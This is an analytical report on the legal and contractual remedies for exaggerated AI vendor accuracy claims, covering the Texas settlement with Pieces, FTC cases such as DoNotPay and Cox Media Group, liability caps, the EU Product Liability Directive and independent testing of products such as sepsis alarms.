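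Consumer protection law can protect organisations as well as households. When the FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold software for handling customers' phone calls, it noted that many of the affected "consumers" were small business owners. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* (2024) describes how the Texas attorney general applied the state's law to Pieces, whose customers were health care organisations.

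Expert buyers may get less protection. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular audience by how a reasonable member of that audience would understand it. The FTC might expect a hospital with its own statisticians to know that a high AUROC does not mean that most alerts are correct. But expertise is little help if the vendor invented the figure or won't show how it was measured.

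### The Pieces settlement

Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, "at least four major Texas hospitals" used a Pieces product, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, a buyer might wonder how a critical hallucination differed from a severe one.

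The number of severe errors also depends on what the rate counts. A rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries would mean at most about 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counted individual statements instead, and each summary contained 20, there could be as many as 1,080. Either figure could leave out errors that hospital staff corrected before anyone acted on them.

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His office alleged that the company's product was less accurate than claimed but did not publish its own error rate. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a company files with a court. Pieces paid nothing, although Texas can make repayment a condition of accepting such a promise (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.58*) and state law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation,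 according to the National Law Review.

Under the settlement, if Pieces quotes a measure of its products' performance in future advertising, it must either disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* adds that Pieces must make sure hospital staff know how far they should rely on its products.

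A hospital would want both the definition and the audit. From a clear definition, it could learn whether "severe" includes a wrong drug dose, but not whether Pieces had counted correctly. An auditor could confirm the count even if the definition was so narrow that it left out most dangerous errors. Disclosure is probably cheaper than an audit, so a company that can choose between them has a reason to explain its figure without having anyone check it.

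Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had accurately stated its hallucination rate. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The release, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), accused the company of making a series of false and misleading statements. The settlement does not establish that accusation, because there was no admission or trial. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can end it after one year on request.

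### The evidence behind 1 in 100,000

The public record does not show whether Pieces had enough evidence for its claim, but it is possible to work out how much it would have needed. If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

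Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it gives about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. If reviewers find any, they have to check more:

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

Pieces had generated far more than 300,000 summaries, so the obstacle would have been checking them. At five minutes each, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person, and would cost $1.5 million at $60 an hour. If reviewers notice only 80% of severe errors, they would have to check about 375,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

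A true claim could easily fail this test. If the real rate of severe errors were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised rate, a sample of 300,000 summaries would contain 1.5 on average, and the chance of finding none would be only 22%.

A vendor could save time by having software screen every summary and having people read only those it flags. The vendor would then need to know how many errors the software misses. It could estimate this by planting several hundred known errors in the summaries and counting how many the software finds, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The result would also apply only to the version tested and to hospitals with similar records.

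Modest claims take much less work to support. A vendor that spends about 250 hours checking 3,000 summaries and finds no severe errors can honestly advertise, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. That result would not justify dropping the reviewers in the earlier example. The hospital could sensibly do so only if the rate was below 1 in 20,000, and establishing that would take 60,000 summaries without a severe error.

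### Four federal cases

The FTC has brought several cases over claims about what AI products could do. Besides Evolv, which kept its customers' money but had to let some schools cancel, they include these four:

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" can replace a human one | The company never tested whether it performed like a lawyer | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers | Individual subscribers |
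| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | The model was suited only to academic text | No payment; emails to customers | People checking online text |
| Air AI | Its AI can replace customer service staff and make owners large profits | The software often failed at basic tasks | $50,000 and a ban on selling business opportunities | Entrepreneurs and small businesses |
| Cox Media Group and two suppliers | AI finds customers through conversations their devices overhear | The service used no voice data | $930,000 to compensate customers | Small businesses |

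DoNotPay is the simplest case of missing evidence. The FTC alleged that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. A customer could have discovered this by asking which lawyers had tested the product. Workado had a test result, so a customer would have had to ask what kind of text the test used.

A business owner who believed Air AI's claim that its software could answer customers might buy the software instead of hiring a receptionist. According to the FTC's complaint, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), the software often could not place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses. Buyers also had to write answers in advance for every question a caller might ask.

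Air AI offered a refund guarantee, which should have reassured buyers who couldn't judge the product, but the FTC alleged that the company rarely paid. Some customers may have lost as much as $250,000. The settlement announced in March 2026 included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended all except $50,000 because the defendants could not pay.

Cox Media Group, an American media company, began selling a service called Active Listening in 2023. Cox claimed on its website that the technology could identify buyers from casual conversations, adding, "It may seem like black magic, but it's not-it's AI." According to the FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* (2026), Cox asked small businesses where they wanted it to listen. When some doubted that the service could work, Cox coached its staff to name Google, Amazon's Alexa and Samsung among "570 different data sources". The service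 actually consisted of email lists that Cox bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. Only a fraction of the people on the lists lived near the customer's business.

Cox had bought the service from a supplier, MindSift, and sold it under its own name. The FTC accused MindSift and a third firm, 1010 Digital Works, of giving Cox misleading marketing materials and answers to customers' questions. Many AI vendors also sell products built on other companies' models, and the case suggests that a supplier that writes a false claim and a vendor that repeats it can both be liable.

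The Cox orders became final on 26 August 2026. Cox must pay $880,000 and the other firms $25,000 each. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that none of them admitted or denied the allegations. For the next 20 years, the firms must keep the evidence behind certain advertising claims, along with any test or study that contradicts those claims. They must keep each record for five years after they last make the claim. This makes it harder to keep only the best results, but the firms must give the records to the FTC on request, not to customers.

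The US Securities and Exchange Commission also acts against exaggerated AI claims, but its job is to protect investors. CFO Dive mentions the commission's 2025 case against the restaurant technology company Presto.

### The FTC's changing priorities

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for generating them. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation, partly because it did not allege that anyone had used the tool to publish a false review. Andrew Ferguson, who had since become chairman, had argued in his dissent from the original case that its reasoning would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

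In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders and change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision to set aside the Rytr order as the first under that plan. The FTC had accused Rytr of helping other people deceive, not of exaggerating what its product could do, so the decision does not show that the agency has become more tolerant of false capability claims. In the decision, the FTC cites DoNotPay as an example of the cases it will continue to bring. It also accepts that a supplier of deceptive marketing material can be liable, as it later alleged MindSift was.

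In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would extend deception law further, the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the argument is that AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that give the best answers they can, so a company may deceive users if it steers a model away from the correct answer without telling them. Under the proposal, this could be deceptive even if the company was trying to comply with a state law, though a truthful explanation of the model's aims might avoid the problem.

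Suppose a model estimates that a loan applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting, and the vendor lowers the figure to 10% to reduce differences between groups of applicants. The lender would want to know about the change, because it affects how many loans will go unpaid. The proposal would help deployers on this point.

The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, calls the proposal "a significant new theory" because it extends deception law from false statements about products to the design of models. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the FTC's usual treatment of puffery, because it bases a legal duty on promises to give reliable answers, which are much vaguer than a figure of 98%.

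It can also be hard to tell which answer is accurate. The early warning model in the college example missed a struggling international student because earlier students like him had done well. An adjustment that flagged him would have improved the prediction, but a regulator might see only that the vendor had changed the model's output for one group. Most wrong answers are not deliberate, and Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reports that hallucinations and technical errors would not automatically break the law under the proposal.

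The FTC has also begun to investigate two of the largest AI developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's account from an unnamed source. The agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

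A subpoena does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and the FTC may find nothing unlawful. But the marketing materials would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they knew from their own incidents. A case about their marketing claims could affect far more deployers than the case against Workado, because so many vendors build products on these companies' models.

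### What enforcement does for buyers

Enforcement usually comes too late to influence a purchase. Cox sold Active Listening from 2023 to mid-2024, but the orders became final two years later. Air AI had been selling its services for two and a half years when the FTC sued. A hospital could sign a two-year contract, drop its safeguards and reach the renewal date before a regulator acted.

Regulators pursue few vendors, so a buyer can infer almost nothing from the lack of a case against a company. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 vendors make claims they cannot support, and a regulator takes action against ten of those 300. Of the remaining 990 vendors, 290 still make unsupported claims, so avoiding the ten reduces a buyer's risk of choosing such a vendor only from 30% to about 29%.

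Even when a regulator acts, a settlement may leave the facts unclear. Hospitals know that Texas doubted Pieces' hallucination rate, but they do not know the true rate. A trial could provide better evidence, although it would take longer. The FTC's power to decide such cases itself is also less certain now. PPC Land reports that a federal appeals court threw out the agency's in-house order against the software company Intuit in March 2026. Negotiated settlements are probably less likely to be overturned, because the companies agree to the terms.

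Past buyers may already have acted on a product's mistakes, so unlike future buyers, they need to know which decisions to check. A refund does not give them that information. The FTC case page describes a notice to DoNotPay's subscribers about the limitations of its legal features. A subscriber who had used the service to write a contract could then ask a lawyer to read it. Workado must email eligible customers about its settlement. The Cox orders require customer records so that the FTC can compensate buyers, but a small business may not find out what it actually bought until the payment arrives.

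Enforcement can help buyers who never hear about a case if it stops other vendors from making unsupported claims. The fewer bad products vendors can advertise with a favourable claim, the more buyers can learn from that claim. A company lawyer who asks for evidence before an accuracy figure goes on the website may help buyers more than a settlement two years later.

The financial threat is often weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5, but it can seek up to $53,088 for each violation of a final order. If a false figure would bring a vendor $1 million in sales and has a 1% chance of leading to a $200,000 settlement, the expected settlement cost is only $2,000. Legal fees, bad publicity and 20 years of record-keeping add to that, but a company that expects to close within a few years may not care about them. Private lawsuits can raise the cost.

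### The case for restraint

Strict rules on evidence can also keep useful information from buyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites health claims for breakfast cereals as an example. The advertisements encouraged other companies to compete on health and taught the public about nutrition, and they would have done little harm if their claims had been wrong. The foundation therefore wants regulators to weigh the benefits and harms of each type of claim.

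Consumer protection law could lead AI vendors to make vaguer claims. A small vendor might have tested its note-writing tool on 500 consultations and found a 4% error rate. If its lawyer worries that the test is too small, the vendor may write "highly accurate" on its website instead, and hospitals will learn less about the tool.

This caution would be particularly harmful if honest vendors were the most cautious. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 40 of 100 products are good and that a third of the 60 bad ones can carry a favourable claim. If fear of the law stops half of the vendors of good products from making the claim, but none of the vendors of bad ones, buyers will see it on 20 good products and 20 bad ones. Their confidence that a product with the claim is good should then fall from 67% to 50%.

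The argument for leniency is much weaker when applied to claims like the one Pieces made. Weighing benefits against harms favours leniency for claims about cereals, but a doctor who relies on a wrong summary could give a patient the wrong drug. False claims also take business from vendors that test their products properly, as Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, argued when the FTC announced the Workado settlement.

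A cautious vendor can make a claim about its product without running an enormous test. For example, it could say that nurses checked 3,000 summaries in May and found no severe errors, and explain what counted as severe. The FTC could make such claims less risky by publishing examples of evidence it would accept for common AI products. A small company could then budget for a test before writing its advertisement.

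## How contracts and liability rules divide the cost of a wrong claim

A regulator can stop a vendor from repeating a false claim, but a hospital that lost money because of the claim usually has to recover its losses from the vendor. Suppose a salesperson emails a hospital that a sepsis alarm "catches 80% of cases", the hospital signs a contract for $1 million a year, and the alarm catches 50%. How much the vendor owes depends mostly on contract clauses that the doctors who chose the alarm have probably never read.

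### When a sales statement becomes a warranty

A warranty is a promise about a product that the buyer can enforce. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a seller gives an express warranty by making a factual statement about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller doesn't call it a warranty or intend one. The 80% claim could qualify, while "the smartest alarm on the market" is puffery, which a buyer can't enforce. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* advises companies that performance metrics in their marketing may count as verifiable statements of fact. Courts disagree about whether software used over the internet counts as "goods", but a promise written into the contract is generally enforceable either way.

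A contract that promises a performance figure also needs to define how that figure is measured. If Epic's contract with Michigan had promised only "at least 75% sensitivity", lawyers for each side could have cited a figure that supported their case, because the measured sensitivity depended heavily on which predictions were counted.

### Clauses that remove the promise

| Clause | Effect on the hospital |
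|---|---|
| Entire agreement | The written contract replaces earlier emails, brochures and conversations |
| Warranty disclaimer | The vendor supplies the software "as is" and promises nothing about accuracy |
| Exclusion of consequential loss | The hospital cannot recover costs that follow from a failure, such as longer stays |
| Liability cap | The vendor pays no more than a set amount |
| Ban on publishing tests | The hospital cannot tell other buyers that it measured 50% |

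The entire-agreement clause affects the salesperson's email most, because it excludes the 80% figure from the agreement unless somebody copies it into the contract. Such clauses are useful because a company with 200 salespeople cannot keep track of everything they say, and both sides benefit from having one document that settles what they agreed. But the clause also lets a vendor make a strong claim to win the sale and then sign a contract that contains a weaker one.

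Software lawyers call a ban on publishing test results a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmark in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. Vendors can reasonably object that badly run tests mislead buyers, but a ban also blocks publication of well-run tests, so every hospital has to discover the same fault for itself.

The best available figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack compares TermScout's data on AI vendors with its data on subscription software.

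| Share of contracts that | AI vendors | Subscription software |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Caps are therefore normal in software, and AI vendors differ from other software vendors more in how rarely they give warranties. Mack does not say how many AI contracts TermScout examined or how large the caps were, and gives no figures for entire-agreement clauses or bans on publishing tests. The data are from early 2025 at the latest, because Law Journal Newsletters (2025) published the warranty figures that April. Even the 17% may overstate buyers' protection, because a product whose manual gives no error rate can match the manual and still be wrong half the time.

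The trade publication Reworked reports that the major providers of AI to businesses all disclaim the accuracy of outputs and exclude consequential losses, and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed warranties, and none assured even paying users of accuracy or performance. A large hospital can negotiate better terms, but a small firm whose staff use ordinary accounts probably can't.

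Some vendors accept part of the risk. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity that covers the cost of certain claims over outputs. The indemnity does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A deployer that switched off a filter because it believed the model seldom made mistakes could therefore lose the indemnity.

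A buyer with bargaining power can put the sales claim back into the contract. Business Law Today (2024) describes a contract addendum that gives the buyer remedies if the system does not perform as the vendor promised, "formally or informally". *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends written performance measures, validation information, audit rights and remedies. Describing the product in the contract also helps. Vorys' *Key Contract Terms and Conditions for AI Products and Services* notes that new AI products often lack the version numbers and public documentation that established software has, which makes a broken promise harder to prove.

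### Fraud and careless misstatements

A buyer whose contract contains no useful promise may still be able to sue over what the vendor said before the sale. To prove fraud, the buyer generally has to show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or did not care, and meant the buyer to rely on it. The buyer must also have relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the vendor was careless. Workado's 98.3% claim would fit negligent misrepresentation better than fraud if its managers honestly believed that a result from academic text applied to marketing copy.

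The law firm CMS explains in *LLM let you down?* that vendors' contracts in the UK cannot exclude liability for fraud, and that a successful fraud claim often restores the buyer to its position before the deal. In some American states, however, a business may give up its fraud claim over a salesperson's email if it signs a statement that it did not rely on anything outside the contract.

Reliance can be hard to show even without such a statement. If Brian Nolan's account of Utica is right, and Evolv had told the district that its scanners were not designed to find knives, a court might ask why the district believed the advertisements.

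American buyers also face the economic loss rule. When a product fails to do its job and the buyer's only loss is financial, the buyer generally has to sue for breach of contract and cannot sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Courts reason that two businesses can account for that risk in the price. Many states make an exception for lies that persuaded the buyer to sign, but some allow it only if the lie concerned something other than the quality of the product, so the 80% claim would not qualify. Courts are often less willing to make an exception for negligent misrepresentation. A buyer who cannot sue in tort can recover only under the contract, subject to its liability cap.

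### Few buyers have tested these rules in court

It is hard to find decided cases in which a business sued over an AI product's accuracy. CMS says that disputes between software vendors and customers rarely reach court because the contracts protect vendors so well that suing isn't worthwhile. Most of the recent American cases are pending or settled, and few concern a measured error rate.

In April 2026 a Catholic health system sued a San Francisco company over a $32 million agreement to combine its data on one platform (Ferrarin, 2026, *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project*). In July CommonSpirit Health (2026), a Catholic hospital group, announced a settlement with the technology company Innovaccer that may resolve the same dispute. CommonSpirit gave no terms in the announcement and said the two would keep working together. Other buyers cannot learn from a settlement like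 this whether the product worked.

Chaac, which runs 111 Pizza Hut restaurants, sued the chain in May 2026 over Dragontail, an AI system that manages kitchen orders and deliveries. Chaac alleges that the system destroyed more than $100 million in business and enterprise value, according to PPC Land's *Pizza Hut franchisee sues over AI that caused $100M in delivery chaos*. Pizza Hut required its franchisees to use Dragontail, so Chaac did not choose it based on a sales claim.

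In a case closer to the 80% email, a California business owner sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice (Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). A 2025 lawsuit over conventional software offers a model for such claims. An insurance company sued Oracle over its NetSuite business software for breach of contract, fraud and negligent misrepresentation, and listed specific promises that sales staff had made before the insurer signed (Mondaq's *Another NetSuite ERP Fraud Lawsuit*).

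A vendor's advertising can also hurt its customers in court. AdventHealth, a hospital group, is suing the insurer Blue KC, which used the vendors Cotiviti and Apixio to review doctors' diagnoses. According to the complaint, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Blue KC wrongfully denied medical diagnoses, hospital alleges in AI-driven claims lawsuit*, Apixio's marketing suggests that 60% of the hospital stays it reviews contain clinically invalid diagnoses. Apixio presumably meant the figure to attract insurers, but AdventHealth uses it as evidence that the reviews are biased against hospitals.

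### People who never signed the contract

A patient whom the sepsis alarm misses has no contract with the vendor, so the cap in the hospital's contract generally doesn't limit what the patient can claim. The economic loss rule doesn't block the claim either, because the patient has suffered a physical injury.

The deployer is usually easier to sue than the vendor, because it dealt with the injured person directly and owed them a duty of care. Deployers cannot escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' made-up answers.

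A deployer that has paid damages can try to recover the money from the vendor, but only up to the cap. If the hospital pays the patient's family $10 million and the cap is $1 million, the hospital bears the other $9 million. Some contracts also shift costs from the vendor to the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* quotes terms that require users of the coding tools Replit, Cursor and JetBrains AI to indemnify the vendor for various losses or claims arising from their use.

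An injured American can also sue the vendor under product liability law, as the student stabbed in Utica did with Evolv. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. FDA premarket approval blocks many product liability claims, but 510(k) clearance generally does not, because the US Supreme Court held in 1996 that a finding of equivalence is not a federal safety standard.

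Congress has considered clarifying vendors' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. A March 2026 discussion draft would treat deployers that substantially modify a system as developers, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

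The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that AI developers count as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a vendor that advertises a scanner as detecting all weapons probably raises the standard the scanner has to meet. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as weapons scanners and sepsis alarms are, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so.

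A vendor cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. Someone else's fault does not reduce that liability either, so a vendor could not pay a patient less on the ground that the hospital had stopped reviewing the system's summaries. A hospital can itself become liable as a manufacturer if it makes substantial modifications outside the vendor's control and puts the modified system into use.

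The Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies because an alarm was defective | Yes |
| Software destroys somebody's family photographs | Yes |
| Software destroys a company's accounts | No |
| A hospital pays for an alarm that doesn't work | No |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, who loses income | No, unless it also causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

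Under the new rules, the deployer that believed the claim therefore gets no compensation for its own financial loss. It has to rely on its contract or on other national law, as do people who lose a loan or a job because of a wrong score. The new rules also don't cover people injured by a system that was on the market before 9 December 2026, although older liability laws may help them.

### Why wrong claims are hard to prove

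A buyer or patient with a good legal claim still needs evidence, and the vendor usually holds it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which a claimant cannot get access to a system without showing why access is necessary, but often cannot show that without already having access. Besides the model, the vendor may control the data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical tools needed to examine it.

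TrueAllele is a program that interprets DNA samples in criminal cases. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts refused in 21. In 2015 a California court thought expert testimony and published validation studies were enough without the code, although most of this evidence came from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it.

In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered disclosure of a program's code in a similar case. It noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also point to FST, a program based on the same method, whose code another court had made public. FST left out some of the DNA data in an undocumented way that overestimated the likelihood of guilt. The defence could show why it needed the code largely because someone had already obtained FST's.

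These were criminal cases, and Cen and colleagues assembled their wider collection from cases they knew, a casebook, news reports and searches, so the collection does not show how often commercial claims fail for lack of evidence. A hospital suing over a sepsis alarm starts in a stronger position because it has its own patients' records and can count the cases the alarm missed. But it lacks proof of what the vendor knew when it quoted 80%. Andrew Norden's slides about Watson's faults were that kind of proof, and the public saw them only because STAT obtained them.

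A patient who sues the hospital is worse off because the vendor is not a party to the case, and courts protect non-parties more strongly against demands for evidence. The vendor may also have replaced the version that failed. Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* says that hospitals may need the developer's logs to explain a failure. A contract that requires the vendor to keep those logs and hand them over would help both the hospital and the patient.

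Deployers can also argue that a person made the decision. UnitedHealth, a health insurer, said that an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay was only a guide for physicians. Patients' families could still proceed with a breach-of-contract claim because the insurer's policies promised that physicians would make the decisions.

Cen and colleagues propose that a court first ask whether the claimant needs more access and could prove the claim with it. The court would then compare the benefit and risk of the requested access with those of the least access needed to reproduce the problem. For the sepsis alarm, the least access might be running the old version on stored records without seeing the code. Finally, the vendor could offer an alternative that serves the claimant equally well. The proposal usefully allows partial disclosure, but judges would have to estimate the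 risk to trade secrets and would depend on the vendor for much of their information about it.

Under the EU's Directive, by contrast, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut either presumption. The claimant still needs enough facts to make the case plausible before the court will order disclosure, but withholding evidence becomes much riskier for the vendor.

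### A lie that pays

In the earlier example of the alarm that costs $1 million a year, assume that the hospital would not have bought it without the inflated 80% claim. Serving the hospital costs the vendor $200,000, so the lie earns it $800,000. The alarm's failures have a 20% chance of causing $10 million in harm, and the hospital would then have a 50% chance of proving its case. The vendor therefore has a 10% chance of having to pay.

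| | Liability capped at $1 million | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's profit from the sale | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Average compensation it pays | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Vendor's average gain or loss | +$700,000 | −$200,000 |
| Hospital's average uncompensated harm | $1,900,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the cap, the inflated claim pays unless the vendor's chance of having to compensate the hospital is above 80%. Without the cap, the threshold is 8%. Better evidence alone would not make the claim unprofitable, since a capped vendor would pay only $200,000 on average even if the hospital could always prove its case. Removing the cap would not be enough either if the hospital's chance of proving its case fell below 40%.

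The example leaves out damage to the vendor's reputation, which can hurt it more than a court judgment, provided that customers are free to publish what they find. It also assumes that the vendor has $10 million. A start-up with only $500,000 can pay no more than that, even if its contract sets a higher cap.

Vendors have legitimate reasons to cap their liability. A $10 million claim is a tenth of a year's revenue for a vendor with 100 customers paying $1 million each, but twice the revenue of a vendor with five. The hospital also controls some of the risk, and it would have less reason to keep nurses checking patients the alarm had not flagged if the vendor had to pay for every loss.

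### Four ways to change the incentive

| Rule | Honest claims | Silence | Price | Small vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding stated metrics | Favours figures that the vendor can meet | Vendors may refuse to give a figure | Rises slightly | Can cope if the remedy is a refund |
| Performance-based payment | Rewards results | Offers little shelter | Higher when the product works | Late, uncertain income |
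| No cap for knowing misstatements | Little risk to honest vendors | Can reward not testing | Hardly changes | Little burden |
| Strict liability | Makes exaggeration costlier | Makes hiding a danger riskier | Rises most | Heaviest burden |

A contract could make the vendor's stated metrics binding by repeating the vendor's figure, defining how to measure it and giving the hospital a remedy if the alarm falls short. An honest vendor might promise less than its average result because performance varies so much between hospitals, and that lower figure would help a buyer plan its safeguards. Mack suggests remedies such as retraining the model or crediting part of the fee, which a small company could survive. A right to cancel would help too. A vendor could still refuse to state any figure, but the buyer would at least notice the refusal during negotiations.

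Under performance-based payment, a hospital could hold back part of the fee until it had measured the results, instead of paying every invoice in full as MD Anderson did. The vendor would then gain little by exaggerating or keeping quiet. But the measured results would depend partly on chance. Suppose the vendor earns a bonus if a sepsis alarm catches at least 75% of a hospital's 50 cases in a year. An alarm with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss the bonus about 19% of the time, while one with a sensitivity of 65% would earn it about 7% of the time. For a large vendor, good and bad luck would average out over many hospitals, but a small one may not be able to pay its staff after a bad year. Vendors will also work towards whatever the contract rewards, so paying for sensitivity alone would encourage an alarm that goes off constantly.

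**Uncapped liability for knowing misstatements** targets the lie in the example without making honest mistakes ruinous. It should barely affect prices, because an honest vendor has little to insure against. But a vendor that never tests its alarm cannot know that the 80% is false, so the rule should also cover recklessness, such as quoting a precise figure with no evidence behind it. Even then, the hospital would have to prove what the vendor knew or ignored.

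Under strict liability, the vendor pays for harm from a defect even if it was careful and believed its own figures. This gives it a strong reason to warn customers about the alarm's limits, since a clear warning may prevent the harm and lower the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. But an honest vendor with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in harm would have to add about $100,000 to its $1 million fee. Small vendors might be unable to get insurance, and some would leave the riskiest markets to larger companies whose products may be no better.

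For a hospital's own losses, the most promising approach is probably a contract that defines a metric and caps the vendor's liability except for knowing or reckless misstatements. This covers both honest errors and lies, at a price a small vendor could bear. Strict liability is easier to justify for physical injury, because the patient did not choose the alarm and had no chance to negotiate the cap.

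## How independent testing can check a claim, and who should pay for it

A contract that promises 80% sensitivity helps a hospital only if somebody measures the alarm's actual sensitivity. If the vendor measures it, the hospital is trusting the vendor again. In an independent test, somebody with no stake in the result tries the product on data that the vendor didn't choose. Some of these tests take place on the wards of the hospital that will use the product, and others take place elsewhere.

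| Form of test | What it can detect | What access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark | Which products do better on the same tasks | A working copy of the product | The buyer's own patients and set-up |
| Third-party laboratory | A vendor's figure that fails on unfamiliar data | The product and stored patient records | Faults in live data, and how staff react |
| Validation at several sites | How much performance varies between hospitals | Records from every site | Conditions at hospitals outside the study |
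| Silent local trial | Missing data, too many alerts, poor local accuracy | A live connection to the hospital's records | Whether alerts improve care |
| Monitoring after launch | Decline over time, faults after updates | Logs, outcomes and version numbers | Harm that happens before a pattern is visible |

### From shared benchmarks to the ward

Shared benchmarks are a relatively cheap form of independent testing, because one set of tasks serves every vendor and buyer. A hospital could use them to cut a list of ten products to three. But vendors can tune a product to a public benchmark, and the tester's set-up can greatly affect the score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

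A laboratory can prevent such tuning by keeping its test data private. In 2025 BeeKeeper AI arranged such tests for heart failure models. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied records without patients' names, and vendors' algorithms could run on them inside a secure computing environment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. But a laboratory that uses stored records can't discover, for example, that blood results reach the software an hour late at a particular hospital.

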